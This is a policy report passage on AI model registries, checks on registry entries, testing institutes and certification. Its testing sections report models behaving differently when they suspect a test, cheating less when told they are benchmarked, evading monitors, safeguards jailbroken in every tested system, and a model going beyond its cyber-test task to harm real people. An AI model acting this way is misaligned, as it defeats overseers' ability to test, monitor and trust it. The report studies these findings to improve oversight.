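Only approved government officials would see most of the registry. McKernon and colleagues feared that competitors would copy designs and that attackers would study test results to find out how to misuse a model. They also expected a confidential registry to be quicker to set up and to meet less resistance from developers. The public could search a database to check whether a developer had registered a particular model.

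When registry information is confidential, outsiders cannot point out what is missing. A separate EU rule requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 of these summaries and concluded that another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here!*, 2026). The searchable database in the 2024 proposal would let researchers check for missing models in a similar way, but not for missing details.

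### Keeping entries up to date

Developers release many versions of a model, and a full entry for each would overwhelm both developers and regulators. GPT-3, for example, grew into a family of at least fifty models. McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers register similar models as a family, with full details only for the most capable version on each measure and just names for the others.

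A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous leader by 20 percent in size, compute, training data or test results for a dangerous capability. A version released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family. All members of a family would have to meet the requirements for its most capable model, to stop developers from putting all their models into one family.

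Every entry would also need to be confirmed or corrected twice a year. A US proposal from September 2024 would have required quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues considered a constant burden with little extra benefit. They thought yearly updates would leave entries out of date because the field moves so quickly.

The 20 percent rule has a gap if officials compare each version with the largest one before it. A developer could then add 19 percent at a time and double the model's size in four steps without filing a new full entry. The twice-yearly update would show the growth, but possibly months late. Officials could close the gap by comparing each version with the last full entry instead.

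The EU has no fixed rule for when a modification creates a new model. Its guidelines offer only indicative criteria, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. One registry could therefore treat a fine-tuned model as an update while another treats it as a new entry.

### What happens to unregistered models

Registration under the 2024 proposal is not a licence, so officials would not decide whether a model was safe enough to release. McKernon and colleagues argued that safety standards were too immature to support such decisions, and that a licence requirement would slow releases and turn developers against the registry.

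Most of the pressure to register would come from customers. Any business using a model above the thresholds would have to check that the developer had registered it, much as banks must verify who their customers are. The registry would give each model a unique identifier and each developer a digital certificate for it, so checking would be quick. Businesses that used unregistered models would face fines proportional to their scale of use and, for large organisations, to turnover. The rule could start six to twelve months after the registry opened. McKernon and colleagues saw little point in prosecuting ordinary chatbot users.

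Developers that failed to register would also face fines, either a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed amount per day.

The duty on customers is especially useful to a country without a frontier developer, because the country can fine its own banks and phone companies. A foreign developer would then have to register or lose those customers. If the market is small, however, the developer may decide not to register, and local businesses would lose access to the model.

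Open models are also difficult to cover, since a developer that gives its weights away has no sales to lose. A government could let the first local company that offers such a model register it in the developer's place. The EU's chemicals law similarly requires importers as well as manufacturers to register substances. But a company that has only downloaded a model's weights may not know how much compute or data was used to train it.

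The difference between a registry and a licence also depends on who can remove an entry. The 2023 Carnegie commentary proposed removal as the minimum penalty for deception. If businesses may use only registered models, removal takes a model off the market, so an official who can order removal has much of the power of a licensing authority. Legislators who want to avoid this would need to limit removal to narrow grounds, such as deliberate false statements, and give developers a right of appeal.

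### Existing registries

The EU's notification duty for models with systemic risk is the closest existing equivalent to the 2024 proposal. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list cannot be complete yet, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

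The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says its AI Office prefers to talk to developers first and holds its formal powers in reserve.

A separate EU database will cover high-risk applications, such as tools that rank job applicants. Suppliers must register their applications, and public authorities must register their own use of such systems. Most entries will be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

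Negotiators argued over whether suppliers should have to register systems that fall under a high-risk heading but that they consider exempt, such as a tool that only schedules interviews. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement, and critics called its proposal a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The Council and Parliament kept the requirement, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026) reported. Under the final law, in the official text on the Council's website, the registration form no longer includes a summary of why the supplier considers the system exempt or a list of the EU countries where it is available. Authorities can still ask for the supplier's full assessment, but the public will see less of the reasoning.

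The Commission has delayed the EU's high-risk AI database and now plans to open it in the second half of 2027, according to Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*. The July 2026 amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules but not the separate article on registration, so Henning suggests that companies may have had to register since 2 August 2026, even though the database does not exist yet. Secure Privacy instead gives December 2027 as the new date for most registrations. This second reading makes more sense because the amendments also postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk. Until that article applies, a company can argue that it has nothing to register.

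China decides which systems must be registered by their influence on the public. Since its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, companies have had to file any algorithm with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" within ten days of launch, according to Convergence Analysis (2024), an AI policy research group. Each filing includes the company's name, the field of use and a self-assessment. Later rules extended the requirement to software that generates images, audio or video, and then to generative AI services such as chatbots. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had counted 346 generative AI services on file. Convergence Analysis sees the filings mainly as a way to keep algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims. Officials may learn little from the filings about whether a model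 could help someone build a weapon.

The United States had a federal reporting duty for little more than a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to very large computing clusters. Companies had to report planned training runs, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of adversarial tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule with quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Trump could abolish the duty without a vote in Congress because Biden had created it by executive order. A registry that other governments are to rely on needs a basis in statute.

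### One global registry or linked national ones

An entry in one of these systems is of little use in another. The Chinese filing omits the compute figure the EU needs, and the EU notification does not cover influence on public opinion. Governments could replace these systems with one global registry or connect the national ones.

A global registry would spare developers repeated filings. Every model would have one entry and one identifier, and officials in any country would know where to find that entry in an emergency. McKernon and colleagues thought several countries might eventually share a registry, but they recommended starting with national ones. Their reason was that only governments have the courts and enforcement powers to impose fines and restrict the use of unregistered models.

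Security is another reason for caution, because a full registry would describe each company's defences and include test results showing what dangerous things its models can do. A thief who broke into a global registry would get this information about every leading developer at once. Governments have lost sensitive records before, as in 2015, when hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management.

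States will sometimes entrust sensitive information to an international body, as they do with the International Atomic Energy Agency's confidential database of nuclear material. That database tracks the quantity and location of material, but a complete AI registry would also hold technical details that could directly help a competitor or an attacker.

Linked registries would share much less. The process could work as follows:

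1. The developer registers in its home jurisdiction and receives a permanent identifier for the model and for each version, similar to the identifiers that US regulators require for medical devices.
2. The home registry copies a few common fields into a shared index: the identifier, the developer, an emergency contact, the release date, whether the weights are public, and the training compute.
3. Other jurisdictions apply their own thresholds to these fields and ask the developer for anything else their laws require.
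4. Test results, security measures and design details stay in the home registry. A foreign authority that needs one of them asks for it and gives a reason.

The governments would have to agree on how to count training compute, including whether to use active parameters and whether to add later training, but they could keep different thresholds. From the same entry of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the EU could conclude that its rules apply and California that its own do not. If developers considered the exact figure a trade secret, the entry could give a range, such as 10^25 to 10^26.

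Linked registries have weaknesses too. A foreign authority may wait days for a confidential detail, although it could call the developer's emergency contact at once. Each connection gives hackers another way in, so the index should not hold information that would be dangerous if stolen. Modified copies of open models would need their own identifiers, with a reference to the original, but many people who modify models will never apply for one.

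Linked national registries are the better choice for now. Governments can start with the few fields they already collect or could easily add, and a break-in at one registry would not expose the secrets held in the others. A developer whose home government did not take part could register directly in each market where it sells, as the EU's rules already require of foreign companies.

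## Checking that registry entries are true

A registry that records only what developers report is no more reliable than the developers. Linking registries makes false reports more harmful, because one false figure in the shared index could mislead every government that reads it.

In fields older than AI, inspectors check registry entries. McKernon and colleagues give the example of the Federal Select Agent Program, the US registry of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. Its officials inspect the organisations to confirm what they disclose, and run background checks on key staff. An AI registry could start with cheaper and less intrusive checks.

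### Seven checks, from cheapest to most intrusive

| Check | False statement it can catch | Access it needs | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness review | Missing facts; figures that contradict each other | The entry alone | Nothing new |
| Cryptographic fingerprint | That the model in use is the registered one | The weights, or a secure chip that reads them | Almost nothing |
| Computing records | Training compute that is too low | Records from cloud companies or data centres | Computing capacity and research schedule |
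| Document audit | Test reports that omit bad results | Internal reports, logs and messages | Trade secrets; details of dangerous capabilities |
| Protected whistleblowing | Deliberate concealment | A safe channel for staff | Whatever the employee passes on; the employee's identity |
| Repeated safety tests | That the model lacks a dangerous ability or resists misuse | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off | Test questions; dangerous outputs |
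| Inspection on site | Security measures that do not exist; hidden hardware | Offices, data centres and staff | Potentially anything on the site |

An official can do a completeness review with a calculator. Suppose an entry reports 400 billion active parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is four times the reported compute and above the EU's threshold, so the official would ask the developer to explain. But a developer that also cut the reported tokens to 3.75 trillion would pass, because the three figures would then be consistent.

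A fingerprint, or hash, shows whether two copies of a model are identical. It is a short string of characters that a program computes from the file of weights. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the weights from the hash. The developer records the hash at registration, and anyone who downloads an open model can compute its hash and compare it with the registered one.

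Outsiders do not have the file for a hosted model, so they cannot compare its hash with the registered one. An inspector in the data centre, or a secure chip that reports the hash of whatever it loads, would have to do this. Harmless changes, such as compressing the weights to run the model more cheaply, also alter the hash, so the developer would have to register a hash for every version it serves. A matching hash does not prove that the developer described the training truthfully, and it does not cover the filters and tools around the model.

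Computing records provide a separate estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

Suppose a developer rents 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second, so a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 65 days. If the cloud company's records show the chips running for 200 days, the developer could have used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. The extra time might have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or serving customers. The check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because the developer then keeps the records.

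Document audits can reveal more, but without a legal right to documents, auditors see only what the developer agrees to show them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release using access to the model over the internet and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR refers readers to a separate assessment, based on much more internal information, for a broader picture of how far Anthropic has automated its research.

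An employee may know that the company left a bad result out of the files it showed auditors. Whistleblowing is therefore one of the few checks that can expose a consistent lie. But it depends on someone noticing the lie and being willing to report it, and in a small team colleagues may easily guess who the whistleblower is.

Inspectors on site can count chips, test security measures and interview staff. But they will learn little about a training run that ended months earlier unless the developer kept logs of it, so a law that provides for inspections should also require developers to keep these logs.

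### "Trust but verify" in California

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined the "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI. Singer and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, explain why the state might begin with trust. Companies have much of the technical expertise, and governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later.

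California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to provide safety frameworks and reports on new models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains.

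The state has much less power to check what it receives. The Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures, so a developer with a vague framework has few commitments it could break. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that there is no dedicated regulator and no requirement for continuous validation. Of the seven checks, California therefore relies mainly on whistleblowing, which FPF's *California's SB 53* says the law protects.

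Singer and colleagues view the law more favourably, calling it a critical first step. They still think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state must also decide how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to examine first. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these questions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author of the 2023 registry proposal, now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

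California's penalties are also small for the largest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $15 million for the same developer. California's fines may still matter if the bad publicity drives customers away.

### What public institutes can establish by testing

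A public institute can show that a model has a dangerous ability or a weakness more easily than it can show that the model has none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Safeguards did improve between one generation of models and a later one. The time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats a model's safeguards in general, rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

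If a registry entry stated that a model always refuses to help with weapons, one successful jailbreak would prove it false, but a week of testing without one would show only that jailbreaks are hard to find. Safety tests are also a poor way to check a model's training compute or data, because they reveal little about how the developer made it.

Institutes often depend on the developer for access. In 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They had each model for a limited period and shared their findings with the developer first, according to NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that many rigorous audits require more than sending a model questions and reading its answers.

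Testing can itself cause harm. UK AISI ran cyber tests on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards disabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

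### Models that suspect a test

Testing a model's behaviour is useful only if the model behaves similarly outside the test and testers can follow what it is doing. Both conditions are becoming harder to ensure. Testers and developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. Pre-release tests suggest that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

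A regulator needs to know whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic looked for this by examining Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated audits. It judged that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

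*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. The models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single task.

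A model can also behave badly because it believes, or says it believes, that its situation isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI cyber incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

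AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The experts who ran the tests have not settled this, so a registry official who sees only the scores can't either. Officials should therefore give a bad result more weight than a good one. They could also compare test results with records of how the model behaves in real use, though those records may contain customers' private data.

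### Different testers, different results

Two competent institutes can get different results when they test the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) found this in its first joint exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

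| Test (score out of 100) | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes traced the gap on GSM8K to limits on the length of the model's answers and to how their software extracted the final number. They found the cause only by sharing code and output logs. The gap on SQuAD2.0 arose because the American testers chose to refine their instructions and tell the model to reason step by step, while the others gave it basic instructions. If a law required a score of 80, the model would pass in Washington and fail in London. The refined method is usually the better guide to a dangerous capability, because a determined attacker would also refine the instructions.

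Scoring is harder when the answer is not a number. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that in the second exercise, on safety in several languages, even reviewers working in the same language disagreed despite detailed guides.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two agents were tested in nine languages to see whether they would assist fraud or leak sensitive information. Two other models judged the results, and human reviewers checked their verdicts. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from the reviewers' on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other's on 23 to 41 percent. The models were usually too lenient, and they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

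The main results came from a single run of 156 tasks per language and model. But in the cybersecurity part of the exercise, which tested two models, whether a model solved a task often varied between attempts. On one set of 79 tasks, this happened on 49 percent of the tasks for one model and 57 percent for the other. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. An authority that wants to compare a developer's results with its own should therefore set the instructions, scoring method and number of attempts beforehand.

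### What a second check adds

Even a fairly accurate check produces false alarms. Suppose a registry has 100 entries, of which 10 are false, and a check catches 70 percent of false entries but wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones. On average, it flags 7 false entries and 4.5 true ones, so about 61 percent of its flags are correct, and it misses 3 false entries.

A second check with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would catch an average of 2.1 of the 3 false entries that the first check missed, leaving 0.9. It would also flag 5 percent of the 85.5 true entries that the first check passed, adding about 4.3 false alarms. Officials can investigate an entry if either check flags it, or only if both do.

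| Rule | False entries flagged | True entries flagged | False entries missed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 7 | 4.5 | 3 | 61% |
| Either check flags the entry | 9.1 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 51% |
| Both checks flag the entry | 4.9 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 96% |

An official could write to every developer flagged by at least one of the two checks, since a letter costs little, and inspect only those flagged by both.

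The gain from a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. If both rely on the developer's logs, a developer that falsified the logs may pass both, and the second check could miss the same 3 entries as the first. Safety tests by two institutes have a similar weakness if the model detects that both are tests. A cloud company's computing records and a whistleblower's report make a better pair, because the developer writes neither.

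A flag is also weaker evidence when false entries are rare. If 1 entry in 100 were false, the first check would flag about 5.7 of every 100 entries on average, and only 12 percent of the flags would be correct. A flag is a reason to investigate, but it is much too weak on its own to justify a fine.

### Relying on another country's checks

A foreign regulator can rely on some of these checks without seeing the model. It can itself do the arithmetic of a completeness review and compute the hash of any open model. For computing records, it could accept a signed statement from the home authority that a cloud company's figures match the entry. These checks are enough to decide whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, if the home authority is honest.

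Safety test results are harder to take on trust. The GSM8K error shows that a foreign regulator needs more than a score. It should also ask for the instructions, scoring rules, number of attempts and a sample of transcripts to check for mistakes. The home authority would have to remove dangerous details, such as steps towards making a weapon, from some transcripts, so the foreign regulator could not fully check those.

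The foreign regulator can also test the public version of a hosted model over the internet. If the results differ from the registry entry, the regulator has good reason to question the entry, but the public version may have different safeguards from the version the home institute tested. Without a verified fingerprint, the regulator also cannot be sure that the two versions have the same weights.

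A country can take part in a joint test without gaining the means to check a result itself. Adan and colleagues examined the roles of all ten members of the international network in its three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of its running a model in any of them. Canada, a much richer country, was in the same position, so money alone does not explain the difference. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

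Singapore and South Korea have since tried an arrangement closer to this. Their institutes agreed on 12 everyday tasks, and each built its own test environment (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). None of the three agents they tested completed every task both correctly and safely. When two institutes get the same result with separate software, a programming error is less likely to explain it. They could still both overlook the same problem, and in this study too some agents behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation.

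A home government may also want its own companies to do well, so its institute may test them leniently. To guard against this, the foreign regulator could choose a few entries at random each year and send its own staff to repeat the tests on the home institute's premises, where the weights would stay. The regulator would check only a few models, but the home institute would not know in advance which ones.

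## Certifying models, companies and auditors

A certificate lets customers and other governments use the result of a check without repeating it. How much they can rely on it depends on what the assessor examined. For a hiring tool, an assessor could test one version and certify that it ranks equally qualified men and women alike. The assessor could instead examine the vendor's procedures and certify that the company tests its tools, investigates complaints and corrects mistakes. Accreditation is a check on the assessor, covering its staff, methods and independence.

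Buyers can easily confuse certification of a company with certification of its tools. A company with excellent procedures may still sell a bad tool, and a tool that passed its tests may come from a company with no plan for checking the next version.

### From written standard to withdrawal

Certification follows much the same steps in most industries:

1. A standards body writes requirements that an assessor can check. "The tool must be fair" is too vague, but a maximum difference in error rates between men and women is not.
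2. A company applies, and the assessor reads its documents, tests the product or visits the premises.
3. If the result is good enough, the assessor issues a certificate. It names the standard, the product version or part of the company that it covers, and an expiry date.
4. The assessor returns at intervals, often once a year, to check that the company still meets the standard. This step is called surveillance.
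5. If the company no longer meets the standard and does not correct the problem, the assessor suspends or withdraws the certificate.

The accreditation body monitors the assessor throughout. It can review the assessor's files and observe an audit. If the work is poor, it can end the accreditation, which casts doubt on every certificate the assessor has issued.

Withdrawing a certificate works only if someone acts on the withdrawal, and it cannot stop people from using copies of an open model they have already downloaded. Customers also need a public list of valid certificates, because a withdrawn certificate looks the same on a company's website as a valid one.

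### Which AI systems need an outside assessor in the EU

Once the EU's postponed high-risk rules apply, suppliers will have to complete a conformity assessment before they sell a high-risk system. Some will need a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved and reported to the European Commission. *Article 43* of the EU's AI Act specifies which suppliers do.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
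|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The supplier or a notified body, at the supplier's choice, if the supplier has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where an outside assessment applies | A public market surveillance authority, in place of the notified body |
| Other sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | The supplier |
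| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the existing product law requires, often a notified body |

The vendor of the hiring tool would therefore assess itself, and no outsider would have to see its checks or documentation before the tool went on sale. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The vendor verifies that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems, and checks that it developed the tool as the documentation describes.

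Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality-management system and the technical documentation, and afterwards keeps the quality-management system under surveillance.

The case for self-assessment is that suppliers know their own systems and that outside assessors could not check every hiring, lending and exam-marking tool in Europe. One objection is that suppliers have a financial interest in passing. The Commission can require outside assessment for these uses without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the work.

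The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, also clarifies that adding an AI safety component to a product does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside assessor, known as a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers avoid using one by following official standards, they keep that option, provided they also follow standards that cover the AI Act's requirements.

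None of these procedures covers general-purpose models, which no notified body has to approve before release.

### Late standards and scarce assessors

A company that follows an official *harmonised standard* has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the standards for the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which brings the presumption into effect.

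CEN and CENELEC were due to finish their standards by August 2025, but the work was delayed into 2026. In October 2025 they agreed to skip the final vote on a delayed standard if national members had already responded favourably to the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. The two bodies would address any comments on the draft only in the next version, so a standard could take effect with known objections unanswered.

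The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. By then the EU had postponed the high-risk rules. The amending law attributes the postponement partly to the late standards and partly to the slow creation of national supervision and conformity assessment.

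The two delays make each other worse. A supplier of face recognition can assess itself only if it has applied standards that cover the Act's requirements. The more standards are missing, the more suppliers must use notified bodies, which may not be ready either.

The EU's experience with medical devices shows how a shortage of certifiers can delay the switch to stricter rules. When such rules took effect in May 2021, notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, had to apply for approval again, and manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices already on sale. There were too few approved bodies to do the work. In 2023, fearing that hospitals would run short of devices, the EU moved the deadline for replacing old certificates from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. The extension let manufacturers keep selling many devices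 certified under the older, weaker rules.

The July 2026 amendments are meant to avoid a similar shortage in AI. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices and other products may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and a single application can cover several product laws. The duties for AI in products begin about six months after that deadline, which leaves national authorities little time to process the applications.

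Approving more organisations will not create more experts. An organisation that can test heart valves may have nobody who can evaluate a neural network. The shortage extends beyond Europe. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance.

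### What a management certificate leaves out

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known international standard for certifying how a company manages AI. Two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, published it in December 2023. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certification body can then confirm that the company does these things.

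ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum score on a safety test and no level of capability at which a developer must stop, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if one accepts a much higher risk that its model will help an attacker. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, but nobody could have used it to predict how Mythos 5 would behave in the UK institute's cyber tests the following year.

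According to the standards blogger adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard because the AI Office found that it did not fully match the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 largely lets a company set its own objectives and decide which risks it will accept, whereas EN 18286 ties quality to compliance with the law. But EN 18286 is still a standard for management systems, so following it does not show that any particular AI system is safe.

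The French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exploited this gap. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. PIP was filling many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV inspected the company repeatedly but announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence before they took place. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had put PIP's implants in hundreds of thousands of women. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a company's business records. However, they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

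EU law now requires unannounced audits of the makers of higher-risk medical devices, and an AI auditor would need similar powers. As well as reading the developer's written testing policy, the auditor should choose some past releases, ask for the original test logs, and use a fingerprint of the weights to confirm that the developer tested the same model it sold.

### Private auditors for frontier developers

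Illinois will require outside audits of the largest developers from 2028. ARI's blueprint sets out in more detail how private auditors, which it calls "independent verification organizations", might work. An auditor could decide whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but only the government would decide whether the framework is good enough.

ARI sees no healthy market for such auditors yet, so the government would start by examining every developer itself. Once an official certified that enough accredited auditors existed for a type of risk, such as cyberattacks, the government and an auditor chosen by the developer would both examine that risk. Eventually two private auditors, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, could conduct most examinations. The government would still conduct some, partly to keep its staff competent enough to judge the auditors.

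The developer pays for the audit in every version of this scheme, and an auditor that depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

ARI proposes several safeguards:

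- Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the auditors.
- No auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.
- Auditors and government examiners would rotate, with limits on moving to jobs at the developers they examine.
- A marked difference between two auditors' findings would lead to a review.

The fund would stop a developer from withholding a fee, but not from choosing a more lenient auditor next time. The revenue cap could also be hard to meet. With a cap of 20 percent, an auditor would need at least five clients, but ARI's rules would cover only a handful of developers. Auditors would need other work, or the regulator would have to set a high cap. ARI says the cap should reflect the size of the market.

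Experimental evidence supports assigning auditors instead. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) changed the system for about half of the factories in a two-year trial. These factories received a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Their auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

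The trial changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment alone is unclear. Smoke is also easier to measure than how readily a model deceives. But the result is a good reason for ARI to let the government assign both auditors, and for the government to repeat some of their tests.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would also use private testers. Under her October framework, the standards agency NIST would set the rules, the government and private testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A committee aide sensibly suggested that government experts would test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, since this may need national security expertise, while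 private testers could examine whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment.

### Approval before release in the United States

In its strictest form, certification requires developers to get an authority's approval before releasing a model. The United States has no written rule of this kind.

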